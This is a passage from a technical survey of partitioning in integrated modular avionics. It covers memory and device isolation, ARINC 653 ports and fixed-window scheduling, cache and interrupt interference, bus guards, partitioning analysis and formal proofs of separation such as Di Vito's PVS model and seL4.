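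Software fault isolation replaces the MMU's checks with checks in the program itself. A tool examines the application's machine code and can check fixed addresses in advance. If an address depends on a register, the tool inserts instructions to check it just before use. Rushby cited a reported overhead of 4 per cent for these checks, a figure from the 1990s.

Certification may be the larger drawback. A developer can certify an MMU and kernel once, but software fault isolation requires an analysis of every application, unless the developer certifies the tool that performs it. Rushby thought the method might suit a processor that runs one critical function with a few minor extras, because only the extras would need the checks.

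It also raises a question about radiation, which can flip a bit in memory. An address that was correct when the tool analysed it may be wrong when the program uses it. An MMU would still catch the bad write because it checks every access as it happens, but software fault isolation would catch it only if a check happens to be in the right place.

Rushby estimated how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a bit flip hits a particular application, and q the probability that a flip in one application makes it damage another. On its own computer, the application's risk is p. If it shares with n others of similar size, the chance that one of them goes astray is n × p × q, but the chance that this application is the victim is only 1/n of that. The total is:

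p + (n × p × q)/n = p(1 + q)

If one bit flip in a hundred led to damage elsewhere, the risk would rise by 1 per cent, no matter how many applications shared the computer. Rushby concluded that bit flips are not a good reason to reject software fault isolation.

Rushby was more worried about a flipped bit inside a large MMU. One wrong bit in an address translation could repeatedly send a partition's writes into another's memory. Krodel reported that the PowerPC registers holding these translations had no parity bits, which reveal when another bit has flipped. Rushby suggested an MMU that checks addresses without translating them, so that damage would require both a bad address and a bad check. Reloading the entries from read-only memory at every partition's turn should also limit how long a flipped bit can do harm, though Cheptsov and Khoroshilov did not test this.

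### Devices

A program usually controls a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the MMU can assign a device to one partition just as it assigns memory. Disk and network controllers are harder to confine because they transfer large amounts of data by direct memory access (DMA). The program gives the controller a starting address, and the controller copies the data there itself. On some computers, the MMU does not check those writes.

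The maintenance application might try to load old fault records from a disk and, because of a bug, give the disk controller an address in the display's memory. The application writes only to the controller it owns, so all its writes are permitted, but the controller then overwrites the altitude. *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan, 2008) lists direct memory access (DMA), interrupts and input/output as common hardware features that can violate partitioning.

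Rushby gave two remedies. Engineers can cut or hard-wire some of the controller's address lines so that it cannot produce an address outside the memory of the partition that manages it. Or they can put the controller on a separate bus, connected to the main bus only through a block of memory that both can reach. Both remedies work even when the controller is faulty.

Applications in different partitions can safely read the same sensor if it only places a measurement in a register. A device that accepts commands is riskier to share, because one application can put it into a state that makes it useless or dangerous to the rest. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected bus, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

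For such devices, Rushby recommended a managing partition that alone owns the device and receives requests from the other partitions. It has to check the commands and pass them on. For a disk, it can give each application a separate virtual file system. A mistake in the managing partition could let one application overwrite another's files, so that partition needs the same kind of evidence as the mechanism that separates memory.

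The kernel could do this work instead, but that would add to the code on which every partition depends. Krodel compared the possible locations for a driver, the software that operates a device:

| Location | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| One partition | A new device does not require fresh approval of the operating system | The driver can serve the device only during that partition's turns |
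| Kernel | Fast response | Activity on the device can take time from partitions that do not use it |
| Split between the two | Fast response, with less code in the kernel | Closer dependence between the partition and the kernel |

Recovery is also easier when only one partition controls a device, because that partition can restart, check the device's state and carry on. None of the partitions can restart safely if several control the device directly, because there is no way to tell what state the device is in relative to the other partitions.

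### Ports and messages

Under ARINC 653, applications exchange messages through one-way ports. *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics Configurations* (Lukić, Friedrich and Durak, 2025) describes two types. A sampling port keeps only the latest message and can have several receivers, which suits a constantly changing sensor value. A queuing port has one receiver and keeps messages in order, so none is lost unless the queue is full.

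The integrator decides in advance which ports to connect, and the applications cannot change the connections in flight. Here is a simple arrangement for three applications:

| Message | Port type | Sender | Receiver | Maximum size | Messages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Queuing | Flight management | Display | 2,048 bytes | 4 |
| Aircraft position | Sampling | Flight management | Display and maintenance | 64 bytes | 1 |
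| Navigation faults | Queuing | Flight management | Maintenance | 128 bytes | 20 |
| Display faults | Queuing | Display | Maintenance | 128 bytes | 20 |

Maintenance sends nothing, so it has no legitimate way to put data into the other two applications. The fault reports have separate queues because, as Rushby pointed out, two senders that share one buffer can overwrite each other's messages.

The maintenance application could still affect the display if it stopped reading its queue of display faults, because the queue would fill up. ARINC 653 lets a sender wait for space in a full queue, with an optional time limit. If the display waited indefinitely, a fault in a Level D application would freeze it. The display should therefore discard the report and continue.

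The kernel can copy a message directly from the sender's memory to the receiver's, or hold it in a kernel buffer first, which takes an extra copy but makes the queues simpler to manage. For large messages, the platform can avoid copying by changing the MMU tables so that the receiver can read the memory where the sender wrote the message. Some designs change the tables only when the receiver's attempt to read causes a trap. Krodel objected that the MMU then both enforces the separation and makes exceptions to it, when it should do only one.

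Rushby preferred a simpler way to avoid copies, a fixed area of memory that the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. Developers must verify the receiver on the assumption that the sender may write any data anywhere in this area whenever the sender is running.

Suppose a route message begins with the number of waypoints (positions along the route), and the display has room for 100. A fault in flight management changes the number to 5,000. If the display uses this number without checking it, it will write past the end of its own array and corrupt its own data, even though flight management has not violated partitioning. The display has to check the number first. If the message is in a shared memory area, the display should also copy it into private memory before checking, because its turn may end after the check but before it uses the number, and flight management could then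 change the number.

An old value can also be harmful. A sampling port still holds its last message after the sender has failed. A time stamp helps, but the receiver can't use it to judge whether the value is still accurate without data on how quickly the quantity can change. Rushby described a proposal by Hermann Kopetz in which the sender specifies how long each value will remain accurate. If engine oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second, and the sender guarantees accuracy to 0.5 per cent, each reading is valid for 500 milliseconds, and the display only has to check whether that time has passed.

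### Configuration tables

The port connections are part of a larger configuration table, which also specifies each partition's memory, processor time and devices, and the responses to faults. The integrator prepares the table in agreement with the application suppliers and stores it where no partition can change it. A platform may hold several such tables. Krodel gives the example of a "get-me-home" mode, in which the platform suspends a faulty application and runs a simpler substitute.

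A mistake in the table that assigns memory to partitions can defeat partitioning even if the kernel works correctly. If the table gives two partitions the same writable memory, the kernel will set up the MMU to allow it. Krodel therefore recommended checking the resulting MMU tables for overlaps and wrong permissions with a program independent of the code that generates them.

ARINC 653 defines how to write the configuration in XML, a structured text format, and engineers increasingly generate the file from a model. Lukić and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), drew the computer, its partitions and their ports in a modelling program. A script then read each part's properties and wrote the XML file. A second program used that file to build a working skeleton of the system, to which developers can add the real applications. In the model, a partition's access rights are read-only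 by default, so if an engineer forgets to set them, the likely result is a trap during testing rather than a breach.

The paper's conditions for a correct configuration include that each memory segment belong to only one partition and that no two partitions' turns overlap. To try the method, the researchers generated a system with five dummy applications, simulated ten seconds of operation and counted how often each partition ran. The partitions ran between 33 and 200 times, in line with the periods set for them. This tests the schedule but not the separation of memory, because no dummy application tried to write outside its partition. A generator also copies any mistake in the model. For instance, the paper's list of port properties gives the maximum number of messages in bytes, when it should be a count.

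Cheptsov and Khoroshilov checked memory more directly. One of their tools compares the finished layout, including the values for the MMU, with what each partition asked for. Since this tool would catch a bad layout, the program that produces the layout needs less evidence that it is correct. A second tool tests the real computer through a small piece of code inside the operating system, which attempts memory accesses with the permissions of a chosen partition. It tries the permitted accesses, which should succeed, and forbidden ones, which should cause a trap. Running the ordinary applications would not reveal a missing restriction, because correct software never attempts a forbidden access.

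## Separating processor time

An MMU cannot stop a partition in an endless loop from using up all the processor time, because the loop need not touch any forbidden memory. The kernel therefore sets a timer before it gives the processor to a partition and takes the processor back when the timer expires. This deals with the worst faults, but smaller disturbances are harder to remove, such as a display update that comes 2 ms late because another partition's device sent an interrupt.

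### Windows and priorities

ARINC 653 schedules the processor at two levels. At the upper level, the kernel switches between partitions according to a fixed table. The table divides a fixed, repeating period called the major frame into windows. Each window has a start time, a length and an assigned partition, and no outside event can bring it forward. Under the 2006 edition of ARINC 653, partitions have no priority, each gets at least one window per major frame, and only the system integrator can configure the schedule.

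At the lower level, the processes inside a partition share its windows by priority. The highest-priority process that is ready runs, interrupting a lower-priority one if necessary. A process can temporarily prevent others in its partition from interrupting it, but the partition's window still ends on time. That process then runs first when the partition's next window opens.

The major frame must be a multiple of the least common multiple of the partitions' periods, so that each period fits into it a whole number of times. *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?*, from the documentation for Xen, which runs several operating systems on one computer, gives an example with periods of 5, 6 and 10 ms and a major frame of 30 ms. If the integrator ran the 6 ms application every 5 ms instead, the frame would shrink to 10 ms, but that application would use more processor time than it needs.

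### A worked schedule

In an invented example, application A needs 15 ms of processor time every 50 ms, B needs 20 ms every 100 ms, and C needs 40 ms every 200 ms. The major frame is 200 ms.

| Time (ms) | Running |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | A |
| 15–35 | B |
| 35–50 | Idle |
| 50–65 | A |
| 65–100 | C |
| 100–115 | A |
| 115–135 | B |
| 135–150 | Idle |
| 150–165 | A |
| 165–170 | C |
| 170–200 | Idle |

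The windows use 140 of the 200 ms, or 70 per cent. C's time is split in two because A has to run again at 100 ms.

Suppose a pilot presses a button that C handles, and the event arrives at 170 ms, just as C's window closes. C's next window opens 65 ms into the following frame, so the event waits 95 ms, during which the processor is idle for 45 ms.

If the work doesn't all fit in one window, the rest has to wait for the next. For example, if an event arrives at 100 ms and needs 20 ms of work, C does 5 ms of it from 165 ms and the other 15 ms from 265 ms. C finishes at 280 ms, 180 ms after the event arrived.

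The integrator could reduce these delays by giving C four windows of 10 ms, starting at 35, 85, 135 and 185 ms. No event would then wait more than 40 ms for C to start, and 20 ms of work would take at most 100 ms. But the frame would have ten windows instead of eight, and every switch between partitions takes kernel time that the 70 per cent does not include.

The windows also contain idle time, because the integrator has to size them for the worst case. If A normally finishes in 10 ms, another 20 ms per frame goes unused. Krodel's FAA report described a proposal to fill such gaps with non-critical background processes, which run only when the scheduled partition has nothing to do. If a process in the scheduled partition wakes up while a background process is running in another partition, the kernel has to switch back, and the scheduled partition loses the time this takes. A partition can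 prevent this by running a process that merely keeps the processor busy, but then background processes can't use the idle time.

Software in a partition also has to cope with gaps in time. *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics* (Bredereke, 2016) calls them "holes" and points out that the aircraft or spacecraft the software controls does not stop while the software is on hold. According to Krodel, the kernel has to store the clock ticks from a partition's dormant period and deliver them when its window opens. With a tick every 20 ms, C would receive five ticks at once at 265 ms. A program that assumes ticks are evenly spaced would misjudge how long things take.

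### Overruns

A partition that still has work to do when its window ends can continue in its next window, as C does at 165 ms, so running out of time does not necessarily mean it has failed. ARINC 653 instead detects lateness in individual processes. Each process has a time capacity, which is the elapsed time within which it should finish, and a hard or soft deadline. The operating system takes remedial action if a process misses a hard deadline, but typically records the failure and lets the process continue if the deadline is soft.

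The time capacity is elapsed time, so it includes time when other partitions are running. A process in C that starts at 65 ms and needs 38 ms of processor time finishes at 168 ms, so its time capacity must be at least 103 ms. If a developer set it to 40 ms, the process would violate its deadline even though it was working correctly.

If A enters an endless loop, it uses up all its own windows and misses its deadlines, but B and C still start on time. The kernel may restart A at its next window or leave recovery to A's own operating system services. Any partition that relies on A for a service must detect that the service has failed and have a sensible fallback.

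The timer does not always help. Rushby cited reports that some commercial processors had instructions that could hang the processor even in user mode, and not every hung processor responds to a timer interrupt. He suggested inserting checks for such instructions, like those used in software fault isolation. Many computers also have a watchdog timer, which triggers unless software keeps resetting it. On the Magellan spacecraft, a design fault in the kernel led to a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog. Such a failure would also stop a computer dedicated to one function, so Rushby treated it as a problem for kernel design and spare computers rather than partitioning.

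### Interrupts, devices and locks

Partitions on a single processor core never run at the same time, but they can still disturb each other's timing. A partition needs the processor and memory to be available at the right time and to work at their expected speed. Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan demonstrated such timing problems, and ways to correct them, on a sample system running VxWorks 653, a commercial operating system.

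If a device belonging to B sends an interrupt while A is running, the kernel uses some of A's time even if it only records the interrupt for B to handle later. The integrator can add a margin to A's window for this, but A's timing then depends on how often B's device is supposed to interrupt. If recording an interrupt takes 5 microseconds, A loses 75 microseconds of its 15 ms window at 1,000 interrupts a second. If a fault raises the rate to 100,000 a second, A loses 7.5 ms, half the window.

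It is safer to mask the interrupt, so that the processor ignores it until B's window, or to have B poll the device, checking it whenever B runs. Both delay B's response, and some hardware cannot mask one device's interrupts without masking others. A few interrupts, such as a warning of power failure, must get through at any time. ARINC 653 also notes that acknowledgements and time-outs on the bus connecting the modules may interrupt an unrelated partition.

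A device may still be carrying out a partition's input/output when that partition's window ends, in which case its interrupt arrives during the next partition's window. Rushby suggested having the kernel command the outgoing partition's devices to go quiet. If the devices go quiet by themselves soon after their last command, the kernel can instead block access to them during the last few milliseconds of each window. If partition A lost access for 2 ms of every 15 ms window, it would have 13 per cent less time to use its devices.

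Masking interrupts does not help with DMA, because the device can use memory bus cycles without interrupting the processor, which is known as cycle stealing. Each memory access by the running partition may then take slightly longer, with no event for the kernel to detect or attribute to a partition. Rushby's rule was to allow only transfers that the running partition had started. Putting the device on a separate bus, as described earlier for protecting memory, also keeps its transfers from delaying the running partition, but requires more hardware.

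Locks cause a different kind of delay. If A's window ends while it holds a lock on a shared device, B cannot use the device, however much processor time B has. The kernel could break the lock, but A may have left the device halfway through an operation. The remedy is to replace locks between partitions with a managing partition, as for a shared disk. Requests then wait for the managing partition's next window.

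### Caches

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used code and data. All partitions on the processor share it, and the hardware that manages it does not track which partition owns which contents. In Krodel's example, four partitions each run for 25 ms in every 100 ms. The first three run small loops that use little of the cache, so most of the fourth partition's data is still there when its next window starts, and it finishes on time in every test. Then the third partition switches to a mode in which it reads a large amount of data and runs a lot of code once. This pushes the fourth partition's data out of the cache, so the fourth has to fetch it again from slower main memory and misses its deadline.

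No partition in this example breaks a memory rule or runs past its window. The third need not even be faulty.

The delay is longer if the cache is "dirty", meaning that it holds changed values that the hardware has not yet copied to main memory. The hardware has to write each of these values out before it can reuse the space. Krodel discussed four remedies:

| Remedy | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|
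| Turn the cache off | Partitions cannot affect each other through it | All software runs much more slowly |
| Allow time in every window to reload the whole cache | The allowance covers a complete loss of cached data | Short windows lose a large share of their time |
| Flush the cache at each switch, copying changed values to memory | Each partition starts with a clear cache | The flush takes longer when there are more changed values |
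| Invalidate the cache at each switch, marking it empty | One fast instruction gives a predictable start | Every write must also go to main memory as it happens |

In the worked schedule, an allowance of 1 ms would take 7 per cent of A's 15 ms windows but 20 per cent of C's 5 ms window. Flushing also delays the next partition's start by an amount that depends on how much data the outgoing partition has changed. To remove this dependence, the integrator has to reserve time for the longest possible flush at every switch.

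Starting from an empty cache makes timing more repeatable, but on complex processors the running time measured this way is not a safe upper limit. Bredereke described "timing anomalies" on these processors, in which a local delay makes the whole task faster. For example, a delay in fetching data may prevent the processor from mispredicting which instructions come next, which would have delayed the task more.

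Cache delays can also cause timeouts inside a partition that finishes with time to spare. If one process sets a time limit on its wait for another, a few extra cache misses may make the limit expire.

### Fixed windows or priorities with quotas

A kernel can schedule processes by priority across all partitions, instead of following a table of windows, and give each partition a quota of processor time. Once a partition has used its quota, its processes must wait for the next period. Rushby called the choice between static and dynamic scheduling contentious.

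The usual dynamic method is rate monotonic scheduling, which gives the highest priority to the processes that run most often. Under simplifying assumptions, every process provably meets its deadline if the total load is at most 69 per cent. The worked example's load is slightly above this limit, at 70 per cent, but higher loads are safe when each period divides evenly into the longer ones, as with 50, 100 and 200 ms.

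Under this method, the processor is idle when the event for C arrives at 170 ms, so C can start at once if it has quota left. C's longest wait is 35 ms, when A and B both become ready just as the event arrives. Dynamic scheduling also lets developers write a long calculation as one process that shorter ones can interrupt. In a purely static schedule, they have to divide the calculation into pieces by hand. Partitions with their own priority scheduling avoid the need to divide it, but the integrator still has to change the table before a new process that must run every 20 ms can be added to C.

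The argument for fixed windows is that they are easier to assure. The simplest scheduling theorems assume that switching takes no time, and the more realistic ones depend on more elaborate theory. A faulty partition may also violate the assumptions. For example, a partition with a quota of 20 ms in every 100 ms might use it in 2,000 bursts of 10 microseconds. If each burst requires 10 microseconds of switching, the other partitions lose another 20 ms. Rushby proposed counting the switching time, and the slowdown from disturbed caches, against the quota of the partition that caused them.

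Quotas can ensure that a partition gets enough processor time, but ensuring that the time comes when the partition needs it is harder. One process finishing early can cause another to miss its deadline. Dynamic systems are also prone to priority inversion, in which a low-priority process holds a lock that a high-priority process needs, while medium-priority processes keep the low-priority one from running. Priority inversion caused communication breakdowns on the Mars Pathfinder mission in 1997. A standard solution is to temporarily give the process holding the lock the higher priority, but the mission did not use it.

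A further objection to priorities and quotas follows from the Alternative Gold Standard. With fixed windows, C starts at 65 ms whether A and B are busy, idle or absent. With priorities and quotas, C starts sooner when A finishes early, so a supplier who tests C with the other partitions empty will measure better timing than C has on the aircraft. Quotas can therefore provide safe protection at best, not strict protection. This matters most when a platform's applications come from different companies, and it is a good reason for ARINC 653 to require fixed windows.

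An airliner has nevertheless used dynamic scheduling. Krodel and Romanski described the power distribution system of the Embraer ERJ-170, which by 2007 had been in service for three years. The system had memory protection but scheduled its tasks by deadline monotonic analysis, which gives priority to the tasks with the shortest deadlines. One company developed both the system and its operating system, so the case is weaker evidence about platforms that combine many suppliers' software.

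Another argument for dynamic scheduling is that a critical application may reserve much more processor time than it ever uses. Every schedule depends on limits for worst-case running times, and in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal of Honeywell Labs conjectured that engineers tend to set these limits higher when they need more confidence in them. He proposed giving each task several limits, each with its own level of confidence, and using them to make priority scheduling more efficient. He evaluated the methods on workloads based on production avionics.

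Rushby saw a way to combine the two approaches by running a fixed partition schedule very fast. A partition that gets 100 microseconds in every millisecond behaves, for most purposes, as though it had its own processor with a tenth of the power, and it can schedule its processes dynamically. At that rate, ordinary processors in 1999 would have spent all their time switching between partitions, but developers of specialised processors expected the switching to take 5 to 10 per cent of the machine's resources.

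A more modest way to add flexibility is to prepare several fixed schedules. A later supplement to ARINC 653 allows this, according to Krodel and Romanski, but only one schedule is active at a time, and engineers must design and verify each one in advance.

### Requests that do not wait for a reply

In an ordinary program, a procedure call stops the caller until the result comes back. Calls between partitions with fixed windows would waste a lot of time if they worked this way. Suppose A requests data from C 5 ms into the frame. C cannot handle the request until 65 ms, and A cannot read the reply until its window at 100 ms. If A waited, it would lose the remaining 10 ms of its first window and all 15 ms of its second.

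If A stopped to wait for a reply, it also could not resume until C replied, and C may be faulty. A therefore places the request in C's input buffer, continues with other work and checks for a reply in a later window. Rushby thought that quotas might make waiting calls possible under dynamic scheduling, because C could run as soon as A stopped. But A would still need a time limit, in case C never replied.

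A faulty application could also send so many requests that the receiving partition spent all its time on them and had no time left to serve other partitions. The receiver should therefore accept only a fixed number of requests from each partition in a given period.

### A node that transmits constantly

The same problem is worse on a bus that connects several computers. A faulty computer, or node, may transmit without stopping and prevent all the others from using the bus, which engineers call a "babbling idiot" failure. A faulty partition can transmit only during its own windows, which for C means at most 40 ms in every 200 ms, but if the node itself is faulty, its schedule no longer limits when it transmits.

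A second bus may not help, because the faulty node may transmit on both. Software on the node cannot reliably stop the transmission either, since the fault may have disabled that software. According to Rushby, the only certain protection is a guard, a separate component that controls the node's access to the bus and fails independently of the node. The guard also needs a way to distinguish a proper message from babble.

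A guard can easily stop a node from transmitting at the wrong time if every node transmits at times set in advance. The guard has its own clock and copy of the schedule, and it connects the node to the bus only at the scheduled times. However, its clock must stay synchronised with the rest of the system. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for safety-critical networks, the guard takes its timing signals from the node it guards. If the node's clock drifts, the guard's clock drifts with it, and the node can transmit at the wrong time until the guard has missed a set number of expected messages and shuts off access. On SAFEbus, an avionics bus, the guards synchronise with each other directly over the bus, which removes this dependence but requires a bus with suitable electrical properties.

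If nodes instead transmit in response to events, a guard cannot tell whether an event happened unless it receives the same data and repeats the node's calculations. That would require a second processor for each node. The cheaper alternative is to limit how often each node can transmit.

AFDX, the Ethernet-based network used on the A380, has limits of this kind. Bredereke described its one-way connections, called virtual links, which each have a maximum message length and a minimum gap between messages. A link with messages of up to 500 bytes and a gap of 8 ms can carry at most 500,000 bits per second, or 0.5 per cent of the network's capacity of 100 million. The limit protects the other nodes only if something outside the sending computer, such as a network switch, enforces it. Even then, a faulty node can fill its own allowance with useless messages, and the receiving computers must have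 enough capacity to handle them.

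## Analysing and proving that partitions hold

A platform can have all the protections described so far and still let one partition disturb another through a resource that nobody considered. Partitioning analysis searches systematically for such resources. It records every known way for a fault to cross between partitions, what stops it, and the evidence that the protection works. A formal proof usually covers less of the computer, but it accounts for every possible sequence of instructions for the part it describes.

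### From shared resources to evidence

The analysis has four steps:

1. List every resource that partitions share, including data inside the kernel.
2. For each resource, list the ways a fault in one partition could use it to harm another.
3. Assign a protection to each of these.
4. Trace each protection to a written requirement, and the requirement to a test or analysis that shows the platform meets it.

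For the first step, Krodel and Romanski divide the resources that an operating system manages into memory, input/output, processors (including separate units such as those for floating-point arithmetic) and communication. For the second, Halwan and Krodel (2002), in *Study of Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Real-Time Operating Systems (RTOS) in Aviation Applications*, give a table of 30 concerns in seven classes. Four of them are:

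- A task keeps creating new kernel objects until the kernel's storage is full, which affects every other task.
- An application passes the kernel an incorrect reference to an object, and the kernel uses it without checking.
- Interrupts arrive faster than the kernel can handle them, and its queue of postponed work overflows.
- A kernel service has no upper limit on its running time.

An MMU prevents none of these, because the application never accesses forbidden memory. The harm happens inside the kernel as it runs on the application's behalf.

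Halwan and Krodel warned against using their table as a checklist. Two operating systems can implement the same feature very differently, so the analyst has to study the particular system. Krodel and Romanski added that it is hard to tell when an informal list is complete. They recommended a vulnerability tree, which starts from a general failure, such as one partition violating the separation, and divides it into more specific causes. A branch ends when it is detailed enough to identify the operating system requirement that prevents the problem. The assessment is complete when all those requirements have been verified.

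Here is part of such a tree for the display and maintenance applications:

- Maintenance delays the display.
  - Maintenance runs past the end of its window.
  - The kernel does work for maintenance during the display's window.
    - A maintenance device sends an interrupt.
    - Maintenance causes an error, such as a division by zero, just before its window ends.

The last branch comes from Krodel and Romanski, whose remedy is for the kernel to postpone handling the error until the faulty partition's next window. If it can't, the integrator must add the handling time to the margin for switching partitions. A tester can check this requirement by causing the error in the last few microseconds of the maintenance window and measuring when the display starts.

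A tree can still lack a branch, but it breaks the review into smaller questions. Reviewers can more easily judge whether two causes cover every way maintenance could delay the display than whether 30 concerns cover every possible failure.

Krodel and Romanski also said that the analyst should assume a partition may contain code that deliberately attacks the partitioning. This assumption is useful even when partitioning only has to contain faults, because a Level D application may have almost any bug, and assuming the worst saves the analyst from guessing which bugs are likely.

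Security research can help find shared resources that are easy to overlook. Blasum cites the security researcher Kemmerer's four conditions for a covert channel, which is an unauthorised flow of information between cooperating programs. First, the sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource. Second, the sender must be able to change the attribute or the time the receiver takes to detect a change. Third, a channel that works through timing requires a clock. Fourth, there must be some way to start the two programs and put their actions in order. A fault can do harm when only the first two conditions are met, because it has no message to coordinate. An analyst can therefore check which partitions can change each item of kernel data and which can detect the change.

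Blasum's rule for kernel data is that at most one partition may modify each byte, unless partitions use it in separate time windows. The partition schedule satisfies the rule because no partition can modify it. The count of page mappings in Fiasco.OC, described earlier, breaks it because several partitions can change the count. The rule also affects the design of memory quotas. One memory manager can enforce quotas for all partitions, but Blasum considers a separate manager for each partition easier to review.

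### A worked table

The table below applies the four steps to five resources that the display and maintenance applications share on one processor core. A complete table would have many more rows.

| Resource | How maintenance could harm the display | Protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | A stray write changes the altitude | The MMU table gives maintenance no write access there | An independent program checks the table; a forbidden write causes a trap |
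| Cache | Maintenance pushes out the display's data, so the display runs more slowly | The display's window includes time to reload the cache | The display meets its deadline with the worst cache contents the analyst can construct |
| Clock | Maintenance changes the clock to gain processor time | Only the kernel can set the clock | Attempts to set it from user mode cause a trap |
| Disk controller | The controller copies old fault records into the display's memory | The controller is on a separate bus | Engineers inspect the wiring and attempt a forbidden transfer |
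| Configuration file | A wrong file gives both partitions the same writable memory | The platform accepts only the approved file, and no partition can change it | A program checks the file for overlaps; the loader compares it with the approved version |

The evidence for the cache row is weaker than for the others because it shows only that the delay stays within a limit. This supports safe protection but not strict protection. The limit is also valid only if the analyst has found the worst case.

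The clock needs more than one row because Krodel described a second hazard, which occurs when the counter that holds the time reaches its maximum and restarts from zero. Some operating systems then adjust every time value in their queue of waiting processes, and the running partition loses the time this takes. A 32-bit counter of microseconds rolls over about every 72 minutes, so a ten-minute test would probably miss the problem. A larger counter or a coarser unit of time makes rollovers rarer.

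The platform supplier cannot complete every row alone. According to Krodel and Romanski, the operating system can control memory and timing once it is running on the hardware, but input/output can affect every later stage of integration. The supplier must therefore pass its assumptions about devices to the integrator, who may have to run more tests once the applications are installed.

### Comparing a shared computer with separate ones

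The imaginary system of separate computers in Rushby's Gold Standard can be defined mathematically, even though nobody can test it. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998), written for NASA, does this using PVS, a program for writing specifications and checking proofs about them.

Di Vito illustrated the idea with two small applications. Application 1 reads a sensor, adds 1 and sends the result to an actuator. Application 2 does the same with another sensor and actuator. By mistake, both store their result at memory address 1001. If the first sensor reads 7 and the second reads 12, the actuators should receive 8 and 13.

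If each application finishes before the other starts, both actuators receive the right values and the mistake has no visible effect. But suppose the kernel interrupts application 1 after it stores 8 but before it sends that value. Application 2 then runs and stores 13 at the same address. When application 1 resumes, it sends 13 to its actuator. On its own computer, application 1 could never produce 13 from a sensor reading of 7.

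Di Vito's requirement compares traces, which are lists of the results that each command produces:

P(D(C), a) = D(P(C, a)) for every application a

C is the list of commands the shared computer executes, and D(C) is the resulting trace. P keeps only the entries that belong to application a. The left side is what application a computes on the shared computer, and the right side is what it computes when its commands run alone. In the faulty case, the left side for application 1 is 7, 8, 13 and the right side is 7, 8, 8.

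Di Vito did not use ordinary noninterference because it needs exceptions for permitted messages, and those exceptions risked exempting too much of the system's behaviour. His requirement covers only the results an application computes, so it permits improper sharing of memory that never changes those results.

He proved that the requirement follows from an access policy for three designs:

| Design | What it includes | Policy | Supporting lemmas |
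|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed memory, no messages | Only one application may use each resource | About 10 |
| 2 | Design 1, plus processor registers that applications use in turn | As for design 1, but each turn must begin by restoring the registers and end by saving them | About 30 |
| 3 | Design 1, plus messages through the kernel | As for design 1, with the same limits on message commands | About 20 |

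The third design required a different comparison because completely separate computers would never receive each other's messages, so their results would differ from the shared computer's even if it worked perfectly. Di Vito gave each imaginary computer its own memory but let them all use a single copy of the kernel's message data, so that each application receives the same messages in both systems. The proof shows that a message command can change only the message data and the memory of the application that issued it.

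This does not cover messages while they are inside the kernel, and the kernel might put a display fault into the queue for navigation faults. Di Vito therefore reversed the method in a further model, keeping the applications together and giving each port its own imaginary kernel. He then proved that the results were the same as with one shared kernel. The proof shows that the ports are independent but not that they work correctly, so a kernel that delivered the messages in every queue in reverse order could still pass.

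Designs 2 and 3 extend design 1 separately, so no single proof covers a computer that has both shared registers and messages, as real avionics platforms do. Each of the three proofs also assumes that every command obeys the access policy. In the example, address 1001 belongs to two applications, so the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is still very useful because it replaces a question about every possible sequence of commands with two narrower ones that have to be answered outside the model: whether the configuration gives each resource a single owner, and whether the kernel and MMU enforce this.

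### Including time in the proof

Di Vito's traces record values and their order but not their timing. If the maintenance application makes the display send the right altitude 50 ms late, the display's trace is unchanged.

Matthew Wilding, David Greve and David Hardin of Rockwell Collins worked on a requirement called invariant performance. SRI International's *Formally Verified Hardware Encapsulation Mechanism for Security, Integrity, and Safety* (2002) describes it as a set of noninterference properties that serves as a contract with application developers. Like the Alternative Gold Standard, invariant performance covers timing as well as results and lets developers verify each application independently.

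Adding a time to each entry in Di Vito's traces shows the difference. Suppose the display sends an altitude of 30,000 feet 12 ms into the major frame when it runs alone, and 14 ms into the frame when maintenance also runs. The two runs produce the same ordinary trace but different timed traces.

Greve and Wilding proved isolation of both memory and time for a small kernel and its supporting hardware, which they called the Schultz model. The design was based on the AAMP-FV, a Collins processor whose internal design and microcode (the low-level steps that carry out each instruction) had been formally verified in an earlier project. The PVS proof had 900 parts, many more than any of Di Vito's, although this includes minor checks that each expression has the right type.

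The team also applied invariant performance to the JEM2, a real-time system with hardware support for switching rapidly between partitions. Its mathematical model was executable, so engineers could run test programs on it. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the model that a proof would not. But the method depends on knowing how the processor works internally, which is much easier for a company that designs its own processor than for a company that buys a complex commercial one.

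### The seL4 proof

A proof about a model does not rule out a programming error in the kernel's code. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray, Matichuk, Brassil and colleagues (2013) proved a form of intransitive noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. A computer checked the proof.

The result applies only to systems that run partitions on a fixed schedule, keep device interrupts off so that software polls its devices, and don't let devices write freely to memory by DMA. The proof covers information flow through memory and kernel services. Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct.

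The proof does not cover timing channels. The speed of a partition's memory accesses can still reveal information about its neighbour, because the neighbour may have replaced some of the partition's cached data. The same mechanism made the fourth partition miss its deadline in Krodel's cache example.

Blasum described what he called temporal normalisation, one way to make switching between partitions independent of earlier activity. The kernel clears the state that partitions share and makes the clearing take the same time at every switch. An upper limit on that time is enough for safety, but if the clearing sometimes finishes early, the next partition can tell that the previous one did less.

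In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom, Chothia and colleagues (2019) built a more complete version for seL4. They gave each partition its own area of the large caches and its own copy of the kernel, cleared the smaller caches at each switch between partitions, and padded the switch to a constant length. They tested it on Arm and x86 processors, whose limited support for clearing internal state made complete protection difficult.

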